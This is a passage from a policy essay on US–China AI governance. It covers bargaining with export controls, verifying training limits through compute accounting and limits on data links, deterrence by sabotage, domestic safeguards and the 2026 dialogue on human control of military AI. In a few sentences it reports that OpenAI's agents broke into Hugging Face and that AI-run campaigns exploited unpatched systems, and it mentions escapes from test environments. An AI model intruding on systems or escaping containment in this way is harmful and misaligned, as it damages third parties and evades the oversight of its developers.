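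A third reply is that a leader can offer to relax controls if its rival accepts limits on dangerous systems. But a leader has the least reason to bargain when it has the most to offer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that if chip controls and strong security kept the United States ahead, it could govern frontier AI through domestic rules and might not need an agreement in the short term. Trump made the same point in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

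The rival must also want what the leader offers. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, so permission to buy more H200s would win few concessions. Rented computing is probably a better offer, because Chinese companies were using a lot of it until November. If Washington wants to bargain with its controls, it should do so while Chinese chips are still scarce.

### Limits that both sides can check

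Two sides can agree to a reciprocal limit even if neither needs the other's supplies. Each accepts the limit because the other does, and each needs a way to detect cheating. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine how the United States and China could detect it.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This needs permission to enter but no new technology. The inspectors would then have to show that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run. In "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a record of what its chips did, and the inspectors rerun a sample of the work on computers both sides trust. The operator has to account for enough chip-hours that the remainder would be too few for a forbidden run.

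At 40 per cent of its peak, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 438 million chip-hours in a year and would have to account for 84 per cent of them to rule out a hidden run of that size. If ten such sites could work together on one run, they would share one allowance for unexplained work, and each would have to account for 98.4 per cent. China, with a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, would need records for 99.8 per cent of its chip-hours. With a limit of 10^27 operations, China's figure falls to about 98.3 per cent, which still leaves little room for bad records.

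Scher and Thiergart think a limit on data connections is especially promising. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions send out only text. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a slow link to the outside. If each exchange during training were as large as Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights, a connection of one gigabit per second would need more than six hours per exchange, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. The same connection could carry the text of millions of answers. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit over time.

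Most other methods aren't ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms from deployable to speculative and finds that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

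Ansari warns that the opportunity to install such meters is shrinking, because it depends on a few companies making nearly all the chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls keep chips in fewer countries, which leaves fewer governments to persuade. But if the controls also speed up China's own production, they create a second supply of chips that only Beijing can equip with meters. An agreement between independent rivals would need Chinese inspectors in American data centres and American inspectors in Chinese ones, which neither government has offered.

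### Deterrence, defence and safeguards at home

Deterrence works through the threat of harm, so it can also restrain a rival that buys nothing from the country making the threat. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected that if one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, others would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, with strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected others to sabotage its project.

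For the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, states would have to detect one another's projects in time and roughly agree on which ones justify sabotage. Otherwise a state might bomb an ordinary data centre or let a dangerous project finish. Sabotage also does nothing about model weights that someone has already copied.

Threatening to punish an attack is more familiar than coordinated controls and needs less agreement. It works on governments, which have territory and assets to lose, but poorly on groups nobody can identify. Attackers who run an open model themselves are harder to trace than those who use a developer's servers.

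Defence works against every kind of attacker, whoever supplied the model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Most organisations can fix these without a frontier model. Open weights can also help defenders. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open models to fend off OpenAI's agents. But defenders have to protect every system, because an attacker needs only one gap, and small hospitals and town councils often lack the staff for basic repairs. Software patches also don't protect against biological weapons, which call for other precautions, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

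Domestic safeguards are the only one of these measures aimed directly at the controller's own companies. A government can require developers to test models before release, isolate test environments and report any escapes from them. It can enforce these rules through its own courts and inspectors, without foreign cooperation. But a government that thinks it is in a race may not want to slow its own side, and its rules don't bind developers abroad.

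If both countries adopted similar safeguards, that objection would be weaker. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could then enforce the rules on its own companies, which is less intrusive than counting the other side's chips. They would still have to trust each other's tests. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a sealed part of the chip that shows whether the tested model is the one in use, without revealing its weights. However, they doubt that existing chips could resist attack by a well-equipped state.

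### The US–China dialogue after Shenzhen

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced.

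Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

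Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should never carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed only that the two countries prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

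The understanding may go further than the one of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. But nobody has defined how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

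Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also said he and Xi both wanted AI regulations. But he has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A training limit checked by foreign inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that position.

The two governments confirmed the next round for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Public reports do not make clear whether they held it. The dialogue remains part of the trade talks, which gives senior officials a reason to attend but exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips.

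A working incident channel would be useful even without an agreement on limits. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Beijing could easily have taken it for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning through the channel would have given Chinese officials another explanation to check before they retaliated.

The United States and China might also cooperate on what they supply to others. In June the United States restricted two models because of their hacking abilities, and China has proposed controls on AI tools with similar abilities. Russia can turn to China when the United States refuses to supply it, but it would have no comparable supplier if both refused. The two countries could therefore restrain third parties even if they can't restrain each other, at least until other countries build such models or someone publishes one.
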